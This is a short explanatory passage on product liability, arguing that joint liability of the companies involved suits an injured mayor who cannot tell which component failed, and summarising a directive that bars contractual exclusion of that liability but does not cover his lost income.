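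Joint liability is the best of the four options for the mayor, who can't know which component failed. The companies have the logs and the cost figures, so they are better placed to argue afterwards about who had control and who could have prevented the error cheaply. For the injuries it covers, the new directive makes the responsible companies jointly liable and bars them from excluding that liability by contract. A manufacturer can still agree not to pass its costs on to a small company that supplied defective software. The directive doesn't cover the mayor's lost income, so his chances of full payment would depend on the country where he sued.
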